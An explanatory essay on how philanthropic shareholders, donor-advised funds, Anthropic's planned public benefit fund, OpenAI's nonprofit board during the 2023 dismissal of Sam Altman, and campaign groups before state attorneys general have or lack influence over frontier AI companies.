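Mike Kubzansky, who runs Omidyar Network, first called an acquaintance at Anthropic to ask whether the company wanted a shareholder who cared about its mission as well as its returns. He was too late for that funding round, but Anthropic later contacted him about the FTX shares, and he called nearly a dozen other foundations. Some couldn't get approval in time. Others withdrew because they doubted their money would affect a company that already had so much.

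The three that went ahead asked for no special rights and, ImpactAlpha reports, signed no side letters, which are separate agreements that might give an investor information or a regular meeting. They hoped Anthropic would consult them, and Kubzansky's main request was that workers have a voice when employers bring in AI. He suggested that Anthropic could give its customers a guide to good practice. He told ImpactAlpha "We're under no illusions" about the influence the shares would bring.

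In *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (Observer, 2024), leaders of Ford and Omidyar argued that foundations should invest in AI that serves the public as well as earning a return. Omidyar Network hoped that even a small group of such shareholders would help protect Anthropic's commitment to safety. This is plausible for a private company whose managers already agree with the shareholders, because a manager who wants to spend more on safety can point to investors who support it. If the managers disagree, a holding this small gives the foundations no way to compel them.

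The foundations' one threat was to sell their shares. All three said they would do so if Anthropic failed to live up to its values, and recognised that their names might otherwise make the company look more responsible than it was. But a sale of $7.5 million in shares would cost Anthropic nothing, because another buyer would take them. Any pressure would come from the publicity, and a foundation can criticise a company publicly without ever owning its shares.

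Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, instead transferred his Anthropic stock to a nonprofit vehicle. He no longer profits personally from the shares, but his philanthropy still has a financial link to Anthropic for as long as the vehicle holds them.

A larger charitable purchase may have followed at the listing. A donor-advised fund set up by Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of the shares, Financial Express reported, 40 times what the three foundations spent. The shares on offer carry one vote each, but the founders' special share decides ordinary shareholder votes. Any four of the seven founders can direct it, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined, including charities. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that they could not swing a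 result "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

### The charity owns the shares and the founder votes them

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives the charity money or shares, usually claims a tax deduction at once, and later recommends which causes should receive grants. The charity legally owns the assets from the day of the gift, so the donor cannot take them back, and the charity would ordinarily vote any shares in the account.

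At Anthropic, some of these votes have gone back to a founder. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds irrevocable proxies over 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed two such proxies, each covering a charity's shares. The owner of the shares cannot withdraw an irrevocable proxy. The charity keeps the dividends and any sale proceeds, but Amodei decides how to vote the shares, even if the charity disagrees.

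At the marketed price, the shares were worth between $323 million and $360 million, at least 43 times what the three foundations had spent. They carry only about 0.03% of the total vote, so the charities gave up very little influence by giving Amodei their proxies. He hardly needs the extra votes while the founders' special share exists. The proxies would matter more if that share lapsed, as it eventually can when too few founders remain, or if Class A holders voted separately.

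Owning shares like these doesn't necessarily give charities influence. Each of the seven founders has 1.6% of the total vote through their own shares, so together they have about 11%. If they eventually gave 80% of those shares to donor-advised funds and kept the votes through similar proxies, charities would own around $100 billion of Anthropic, but the founders would still cast the votes on the donated shares, roughly 9% of the total. The pledge doesn't require this arrangement, but the two existing proxies are a precedent for it.

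Anthropic's employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters but no economic rights. thezvi explains that an employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who pledges more therefore gains power over the company, but the charity that will receive the gift does not. Anthropic may see such a pledge as evidence that an employee cares more about the mission than the share price. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares, so the votes also reward loyalty.

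### The 5% fund and the founders' pledge

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, which excludes stock options, the shares would be worth about $55 billion, about 30 times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. The plan needs shareholders' approval. Possible uses include large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, such as those who have lost their jobs to AI.

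The board may also add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a starting figure, but it can decline to. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic has not disclosed the starting figure, whether the fund's stake has a ceiling, or exactly how the steps work. If each step is 50% of the starting figure, the fund could reach 9% once Anthropic was worth twice that figure. If each step is 50% above the last, the fund could reach 9% only once Anthropic was worth 2.25 times the starting figure.

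The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic will own outright, not an independent charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could give in more ways than a tax-exempt charity can. The fund therefore has no separate owner who could oppose Anthropic, and the fund will not vote its shares. A nonprofit may receive a great deal of money from the fund, but the money gives it no right to influence the company.

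Anthropic has said it will publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months. The most useful detail for nonprofits will be who chooses the recipients. A critic of Anthropic could plausibly receive a grant if outside trustees with fixed terms make the decisions, but many critics won't apply if company executives do. Theo Francis's Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), contrasted the announcement of the fund with the secrecy that still covers much of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's terms. Being generous with shares and being open about control are separate decisions, and Anthropic had gone further on the first.

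The seven founders' pledge to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes could be larger than the fund. They would together hold about 1.67 billion shares after the share sales planned for the listing, so 80% would be 1.34 billion shares, worth $94 billion to $104 billion at the marketed price. Anthropic also matches some of the equity that employees pledge, and about half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Together, the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee scheme would dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

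Some of these promises are more binding than others. Shares already in a donor-advised fund belong to a charity. A founder who has only made a pledge can still choose the recipient and, within limits, the date, and a charity that the pledge doesn't name can't enforce it. Until the founders give the shares away, thousands of nonprofits can hope for some of the money, and that hope may affect how they behave.

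### Influence or dependence?

Money can give a nonprofit influence indirectly, by letting it hire researchers who understand frontier models well enough to question a company's claims, or lawyers who know which official to approach. Donations from Anthropic employees could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, its largest funder. If dozens of employees gave separately, a nonprofit that annoyed one donor could turn to another.

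AI companies sometimes pay for advocacy that could constrain them. Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, a political group that wants companies to disclose more about their models and opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws unless they come with stronger safeguards. Anthropic argued that effective regulation would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours". On this view, a nonprofit with similar aims would be foolish to turn down the money, because it could do less to push for regulation of the same company without it.

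The opposing view is that a donor can tilt public debate towards its own position by choosing whom to fund, even if it silences no one and every grantee speaks sincerely. Public First Action also supports export controls on chips and rules focused on biological weapons and cyberattacks, a programme Anthropic agrees with. Anthropic would be less likely to fund a group that wanted it to stop training new models, and over several years the better-funded groups would tend to be those whose demands the company could accept.

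Nonprofits can also come to depend on a company's product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Corps programme pays for fellows to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, along with free credits for Claude. A $10,000 grant is unlikely to stop a charity from criticising Anthropic. But a charity that has rebuilt its casework around free software may find it harder to give up the company's support, because it would then have to pay for the software or retrain its staff.

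The most serious worry is that owning shares gives a nonprofit a financial reason not to slow the company down. Suppose a safety group has an endowment of $20 million, half of it in Anthropic stock, and campaigns to delay a new model. If it succeeds and the share price falls by 10%, the group loses $1 million. The group could avoid this by selling its shares, but a group that expects its next grant from an Anthropic employee would still be exposed, because the donor's wealth would fall too. Around $100 billion in founders' pledges is tied to Anthropic's share price, so much of the future funding for AI safety may depend on the success of a company that safety groups would sometimes need to slow down.

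Anthropic said nobody would use the 5% fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This should reassure people who fear a company controlling a $55 billion political fund. But nonprofits often influence AI companies by persuading lawmakers and officials, and the fund apparently couldn't pay for much of that work.

There is not much direct evidence for either view, because most of the money has yet to arrive. The argument about dependence seems stronger for groups that investigate or campaign against AI companies, because their value lies in being willing to displease those companies. Dependence matters much less for a malaria charity, which isn't trying to influence AI companies and can sell its shares the day it receives them. For a watchdog, the terms of a gift matter more than the amount, because an irrevocable cash gift leaves it free to criticise in a way that a larger grant reviewed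 by the donor every year does not.

### Price and influence

In the cases here, the sum invested is a poor guide to the formal say that came with it.

| Holder | Money or shares | Formal say |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy at OpenAI | $30M over three years | One board seat, one of four by 2018 |
| FTX at Anthropic | Roughly $500M | Few votes or none |
| Amazon at Anthropic | $13B, with up to $20B more | No ordinary votes |
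| Google at Anthropic | $12B, with up to $30B more | No ordinary votes |
| Three foundations at Anthropic | $7.5M | No special rights |
| Donor-advised funds at Anthropic | 4.6M shares | Dario Amodei votes the shares |
| Public Benefit Fund at Anthropic | 5% of the shares (planned) | No ordinary votes |

Amazon had invested more than 400 times what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, and has no comparable seat. Funders got a seat or a vote only where the recipient agreed to grant one, and recipients wanted different things in return. OpenAI in 2017 may have valued the endorsement of a respected funder. Anthropic wanted capital and computers from companies that it did not want as voters, and it could offer them shares that rose enormously in value. The three foundations got no special rights for $7.5 million, and FTX got few for $500 million, so a nonprofit cannot assume that a larger stake would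 give it a say.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Open Philanthropy's grant is the only case with a board seat, and it differs from the others in many other ways: it was made in 2017, the recipient was a young nonprofit laboratory, and the funder's leader was engaged to the sister of one of the laboratory's researchers. Any of these could explain the seat better than the grant does. A useful test would compare donors who gave different sums to the same company at about the same time, including those who asked for a seat and were refused, but nobody publishes a list of refusals.

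A formal say is also only a rough measure of leverage. Amazon may influence Anthropic more through its cloud contract than Karnofsky ever influenced OpenAI through his board vote. The power of a director's vote is visible mainly when a board openly uses its power against management, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

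## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive?

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later they agreed to his return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The dismissal is the clearest case so far of a nonprofit using its legal power against the managers of a frontier AI company.

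### A board that answered to nobody

The nonprofit owned very little of the business it controlled. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* puts its share at about 2%, based on 2023 reporting, plus a right to all profits above the caps investors had accepted. Microsoft owned 49% of the main operating company. But the nonprofit also owned the small company that managed the business, as Aprill, Loui and Horwitz explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), so its directors had the final say.

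When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, every investor and employee had to agree in writing that the duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). The directors owed no duty to investors, and investors could not vote to replace them. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article published just after the crisis, a majority of directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself. State attorneys general could in principle act against directors who neglected the charity's purpose, but Aprill and colleagues describe Delaware as remarkably hands-off.

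The board had six members. Three were co-founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders with no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The outsiders were one vote short of a majority, so they needed a co-founder's support to dismiss Altman.

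Sutskever provided it. He explained his reasons under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until several directors left. He was waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Five of the eight directors in 2019 had been outsiders, so the board's formal independence had evidently not been enough for him.

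### The case against Altman

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. He accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks and believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away if he learned of them.

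The memo relied heavily on what Murati had told Sutskever. He suggested people the directors might want to interview, but did not recall discussing those interviews with them. It had not occurred to him to check several of the stories himself. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The outsiders also had grievances. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He had not told them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, as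 Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026).

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board voted on Thursday 16 November and announced the result the next day. In the statement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered their oversight, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They named Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.

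Microsoft began planning almost at once to take in OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reported, citing later testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever dated the approach to Saturday the 18th or possibly the Sunday. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI had already announced in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would squeeze out safety work.

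At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer made legal sense because the nonprofit existed to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and a charity can conclude that its business no longer serves its purpose. It was also the only position that would have let the directors disregard a threat to wreck the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

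On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. A former chief executive of GitHub had reportedly declined the job, according to a running roundup by Search Engine Journal.

By Monday Microsoft had agreed to hire Altman and Brockman and was ready to take their colleagues too. OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have "imploded" without Altman's 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026) counts more than 700 signatures from roughly 770 employees, while Aprill and colleagues cite a report of 95%, or about 730 people. Sutskever also signed. Nadella said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change and that "surprises are bad", as Jones reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*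 (2023). Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

The three outside directors could still outvote Sutskever after he changed his mind, because the board had only four members once Altman and Brockman were gone. They could have looked for another chief executive and let the staff leave, and no investor had a vote to stop them.

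Late on Tuesday the 21st, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

| Director | Part in the dismissal | On the new board in November 2023? |
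|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Dismissed | No (rejoined in March 2024) |
| Greg Brockman | Removed as chairman | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted to dismiss | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted to dismiss | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted to dismiss | No |
| Helen Toner | Voted to dismiss | No |

The old board seems to have obtained three concessions in return for giving way. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, one of the directors who had voted against Altman remained, and the new board promised an independent review. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, the messages he and Taylor sent to staff, Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working with him on the solution. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, according to the same messages.

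### Why four votes were not enough

The directors had formal authority throughout and lost real authority within a weekend, mostly to people who had no vote.

OpenAI could perhaps have replaced fifty departing engineers, but not nine-tenths of its staff. The letter turned hundreds of separate decisions into a joint threat, and Microsoft made the threat easier to carry out, since employees who left could keep their colleagues and their leader. This mattered most to people who couldn't risk being out of work. An employee on a temporary work visa who was applying for a green card wrote on Twitter that many colleagues in a similar situation had signed, and was confident that "we will be taken care of". Salesforce was also making offers to OpenAI's researchers. In the end nobody had to choose, and Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so it remains unclear how many would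 have moved.

Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. It was therefore OpenAI's largest investor, its main supplier and the most likely new employer of its staff, and it did not need a board seat to have influence. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Even if Nadella never threatened to withhold computing, the directors could hardly have moved OpenAI to another supplier within days while its staff were leaving.

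Employees had a financial reason to want the crisis to end. OpenAI was arranging a deal that would have let staff sell their existing shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. By Saturday, The Information had reported that the dismissal had jeopardized the deal. Aprill and colleagues thought the protest letter would have meant more if its signatories had not had an interest in selling their shares.

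That interest is a reason to give the letter less weight, but not to dismiss it. It explains why employees wanted to prevent a collapse better than why they wanted Altman in particular, unless they thought investors would refuse to buy without him. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. He is hardly typical, though, because he had voted for the dismissal.

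The directors made all this worse by refusing to give specific reasons. Nadella told the jury in 2026 that he never received "a specific answer", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'*. Courthouse News reported that he was also trying to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google, so he had a reason to act quickly whatever the board told him.

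Losing Murati's support probably hurt the board more than losing Nadella's. She supplied much of the evidence, ran the company for the first two days, and was best placed to tell staff that the complaints were real. Yet she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and she wanted Altman back. Secrecy may have helped the directors reach the vote, but it left them with no one inside the company prepared to defend their decision.

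### The accounts disagree, though less than they seem to

Toner wrote in November 2023 that the dismissal concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work. At the trial she attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than to any one act. Fortune (2026) reported that McCauley also gave evidence. According to ABC7 News, the former directors and executives said Altman had resisted the board's oversight and alleged that he had been dishonest with senior staff. Altman denied this, telling the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

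The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster comes to a close* (2024) noted that OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024.

Parts of that summary favour the old directors. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that their public statement accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith. But the firm also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can properly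 dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so this conclusion does not show that the dismissal was improper.

Taylor and Summers cleared Altman of conduct that required dismissal, recommended that the full board endorse his return, and expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. Taylor described the cause as "simply a breakdown in trust", unconnected with product safety or security, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to customers. Toner's account is fairly close to this, since she also put candour first. Altman's alleged misreporting of safety approvals is a matter of both trust and safety, because directors need to be able to rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews.

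The review's reliability is uncertain. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the same agreement that brought Altman back, so a harsh finding would have called their appointment into question. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was the firm's failure to tell the public what really happened, which troubled her even more than the removal of the directors who had voted against Altman. The full report would let outsiders judge whether the summary was fair.

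The trial produced much new evidence about Altman's candour, and some that complicates the case against him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026) quotes Murati saying that Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that problems continued after he returned, but also that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), thought that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. But Murati could consistently have thought Altman deceptive and believed that removing him this way would destroy the company.

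Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering material on Altman, according to RTÉ, but in his deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Perhaps he spent most of the year collecting complaints and little of it testing them or preparing for the reaction. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Toner disputed Sutskever's account of the Anthropic merger talks after his deposition became public, the Marketing AI Institute reported. He had called her the director most supportive of a merger, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach.

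### Was the power empty, or badly used?

In June 2023, Altman described the board as a safeguard against himself, saying, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After Altman returned, the philosopher Toby Ord commented, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Both remarks appear in a Wired article reposted by Ray's Curation (2023). On Ord's reading, a nonprofit keeps control only as long as staff and investors tolerate it. Aprill and colleagues similarly wrote that Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge.

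There is considerable evidence for this. Microsoft started planning to absorb the staff before it could have known whether the directors had good reasons for the dismissal. The dismissal would have put the share sale at risk under almost any explanation, and the staff could have taken their expertise elsewhere just as easily. If those pressures decided the outcome, a longer statement from the board on Friday would have changed little.

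Others could reasonably reply that the dismissal was not a fair test of the board's power, because the directors could have prepared better. They could have interviewed the people in Sutskever's memo and heard Altman's answer. Before the vote, they could have secured Murati's public support or chosen a different interim chief executive. They might also have briefed Microsoft shortly before the announcement, and perhaps waited until employees had sold their shares. Murati, Nadella and Shear all complained about the lack of reasons or the poor process, even though the board itself had chosen Shear. People who have already decided to oppose a board may criticize its procedure because it is a convenient objection, but that explanation fits Murati poorly, since she agreed with much of the substance of the board's concerns.

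Preparation would also have been risky, because each additional interview made a leak more likely, and Sutskever feared that Altman would prevent the vote if he heard of it. But that danger ended once the directors had voted. They may still have worried about a lawsuit or about exposing Murati, but on Friday evening they could have published more than a single phrase about candour.

They also did not need to persuade every employee. If 95% of the 770 employees leave, about 40 remain and the company is effectively finished. The board would still control a functioning, though badly damaged, company with more than 460 employees if only 40% left. A documented case for the dismissal, backed by Murati, could plausibly have held departures to about that level. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that nonprofit control is empty than Ord's remark suggests. But the testimony does not show that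 a well-prepared board would have won, because employees who disagreed could still have accepted Microsoft's offer.

Records from that weekend could help separate the two readings. Almost everybody signed the letter, so the order in which people signed might reveal more than who signed. A rush of signatures after Microsoft's offer would suggest that the outside option mattered, while early signatures from those with the most shares to sell would suggest that money did. If staff messages were mostly about the missing explanation, the case for a better-prepared board would be stronger. Microsoft's internal messages might show whether Nadella would have held back his offer if he had received a specific answer.

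Employees' later behavior is weaker evidence. By November 2026 the trial had made much of the board's case public, and Altman was still chief executive, as Stokel-Walker noted. That fits Ord's view, but much of the staff had changed by then, and no board was asking them to choose. A second dismissal would be far more informative if it followed a proper inquiry, came with published reasons, and happened at a company that bought its computing from several suppliers. If that board also gave way within a week, poor preparation would no longer be a good explanation for why the first one did.

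## How did groups with no stake change OpenAI's restructuring?

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the legal power to do so but failed to keep him out. A year later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The groups that opposed the plan owned no shares, appointed no directors and probably couldn't have sued. But OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan after the groups took their case to two state officials who could have gone to court.

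### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity must use its assets, and whatever they grow into, for its stated purpose. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 on the basis that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", so its control of the company that makes ChatGPT was a charitable asset. Directors may sell such an asset, but the charity should receive fair value and spend the proceeds on its purpose.

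OpenAI's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, and state attorneys general enforce that purpose on the public's behalf. OpenAI answers to two of them because it is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California. Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue over a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then decided in *Holt* that trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" could sue too, partly because one official cannot police every charity. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Elon Musk's federal case against OpenAI, sets out this history.

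A campaign group is not a trustee, and a strong interest in AI safety probably wouldn't count as a special interest. California's attorney general can authorise a private party to sue in the state's name, but can refuse. The group's realistic option is to persuade the attorney general to act. A well-argued letter can do this and costs far less than a lawsuit, but the attorney general then decides what to demand and what to concede in return.

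The attorneys general could have sued to block the restructuring. Investors don't like to put billions into a company whose ownership a court might later undo, so in practice OpenAI needed both to say they would not object. This gave them something close to a shareholder's veto, which gives the most leverage when the other side badly wants the deal.

### The plan and its opponents

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, and would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that this would leave the nonprofit better funded and better able to serve the mission. Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or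 9% to 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used.

Former employees objected almost immediately. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would give the company an excuse to become a normal business.

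Two coalitions took the argument to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain was the work of very few people. Four of them signed its later assessment of the deal: Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had three full-time employees. EyesOnOpenAI was broader, with several dozen mostly Californian charities and community groups, including the San Francisco Foundation. Not For Private Gain mainly wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the technology, while EyesOnOpenAI was more concerned that the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets should go to a charity independent of the company.

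If the four signatories had worked on nothing else for a year, at $200,000 each, their work would have cost $800,000. OpenAI was worth $300 billion that spring, 375,000 times as much.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general of California and Delaware an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring plan. Former OpenAI employees petitioned them to block it that same month (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The former employees' support mattered because state lawyers have little means of judging how an AI company works internally, and people who had worked at OpenAI could explain what the nonprofit's control was for.

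### From the reversal to the agreements

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees that the board had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general, according to Fortune (2025). It isn't clear who the civic leaders were. OpenAI had recently appointed a commission to advise it on its nonprofit work. In a letter to California's attorney general later that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the commission would learn from civic leaders who shared its vision for AI. Altman may have been referring mostly to people OpenAI had chosen to consult, so his statement is weak evidence that the company was listening to its critics.

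The reversal also settled less than it seemed to. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would have control and a large shareholding, but the new company's directors would weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, and OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' profits. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Not For Private Gain was not satisfied and wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May.

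More than five months of private negotiation followed. The agreements reached in late October imposed 20 requirements on OpenAI. Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes because of the discussions and was better for them.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with the December plan and with the old structure, most of which the coalition had wanted to keep. The table summarizes that comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people can.

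| What the groups wanted to keep | December 2024 plan | What the attorneys general obtained | What the nonprofit or the public lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Balanced against profit at best | Mission alone counts in safety and security decisions | Priority in other decisions, such as lobbying |
| Nonprofit control | A minority shareholder's rights | Power to appoint directors and to halt a model's release | Direct control of how the business is managed |
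| State oversight | Almost none over the company | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of changes that narrow the nonprofit's rights | Broad oversight of commercial operations |
| Mostly independent directors | No requirement | Required | The company's board decides who is independent |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | None | None beyond the general safety powers | The right to keep AGI out of commercial use |
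| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safer project that is close to AGI | Not mentioned | Company adopts the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise | Not in the certificate of incorporation, so not legally binding on the company |
| All profits above investors' caps | Not mentioned | 26% stake, plus a warrant for more shares | The caps, and every dollar above them |

Not For Private Gain considered the outcome substantially better than the December plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI described the outcome as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The two judgements are compatible because OpenAI was comparing itself with other AI companies, most of which have no nonprofit above them, while the coalition was comparing the new nonprofit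 with the old one.

Losing the profit caps was probably the largest financial loss. The old caps allowed investors up to 100 times their original stake, and an OpenAI witness testified that the caps totaled more than $250 billion. The comparison below assumes a total of exactly $250 billion and shows the nonprofit's share of all the profits OpenAI ever pays out under the old and new rules. It excludes the nonprofit's small direct stake under the old rules and its warrant under the new ones.

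| Total paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's share, old rules | Nonprofit's share, new rules (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| $200B | $0 | $52B |
| $338B | $88B | $88B |
| $1T | $750B | $260B |
| $3T | $2.75T | $780B |

The restructuring leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but far worse off if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, which is the case the caps were meant for. The break-even point may be much higher than $338 billion, because later investors had their own caps. Microsoft alone could claim up to $60 billion on its 2023 investment, and that limit was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI has not disclosed the full caps or the size of the warrant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

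The warrant also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed when it decides whether a model is safe to release, because the warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

### How much was the groups' doing?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI around spring 2024, about a year before the coalition's open letter, judging by his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which describes an investigation lasting a year and a half. Other outsiders may have helped start it, since Public Citizen, a consumer group, had asked Bonta in January 2024 to examine whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. But his office had a legal duty to review such a large transfer of charitable assets, and it would probably have demanded concessions even if nobody had written to it.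 At least one concession, OpenAI's promise to Bonta that it would stay in California, reflects the state's own interests.

Musk was putting pressure on OpenAI at the same time. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring, but indicated that she would be inclined to block it if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. In that case, she wrote, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers therefore knew two months before the reversal that they might lose the whole plan at trial. Keeping the nonprofit in control made that less likely.

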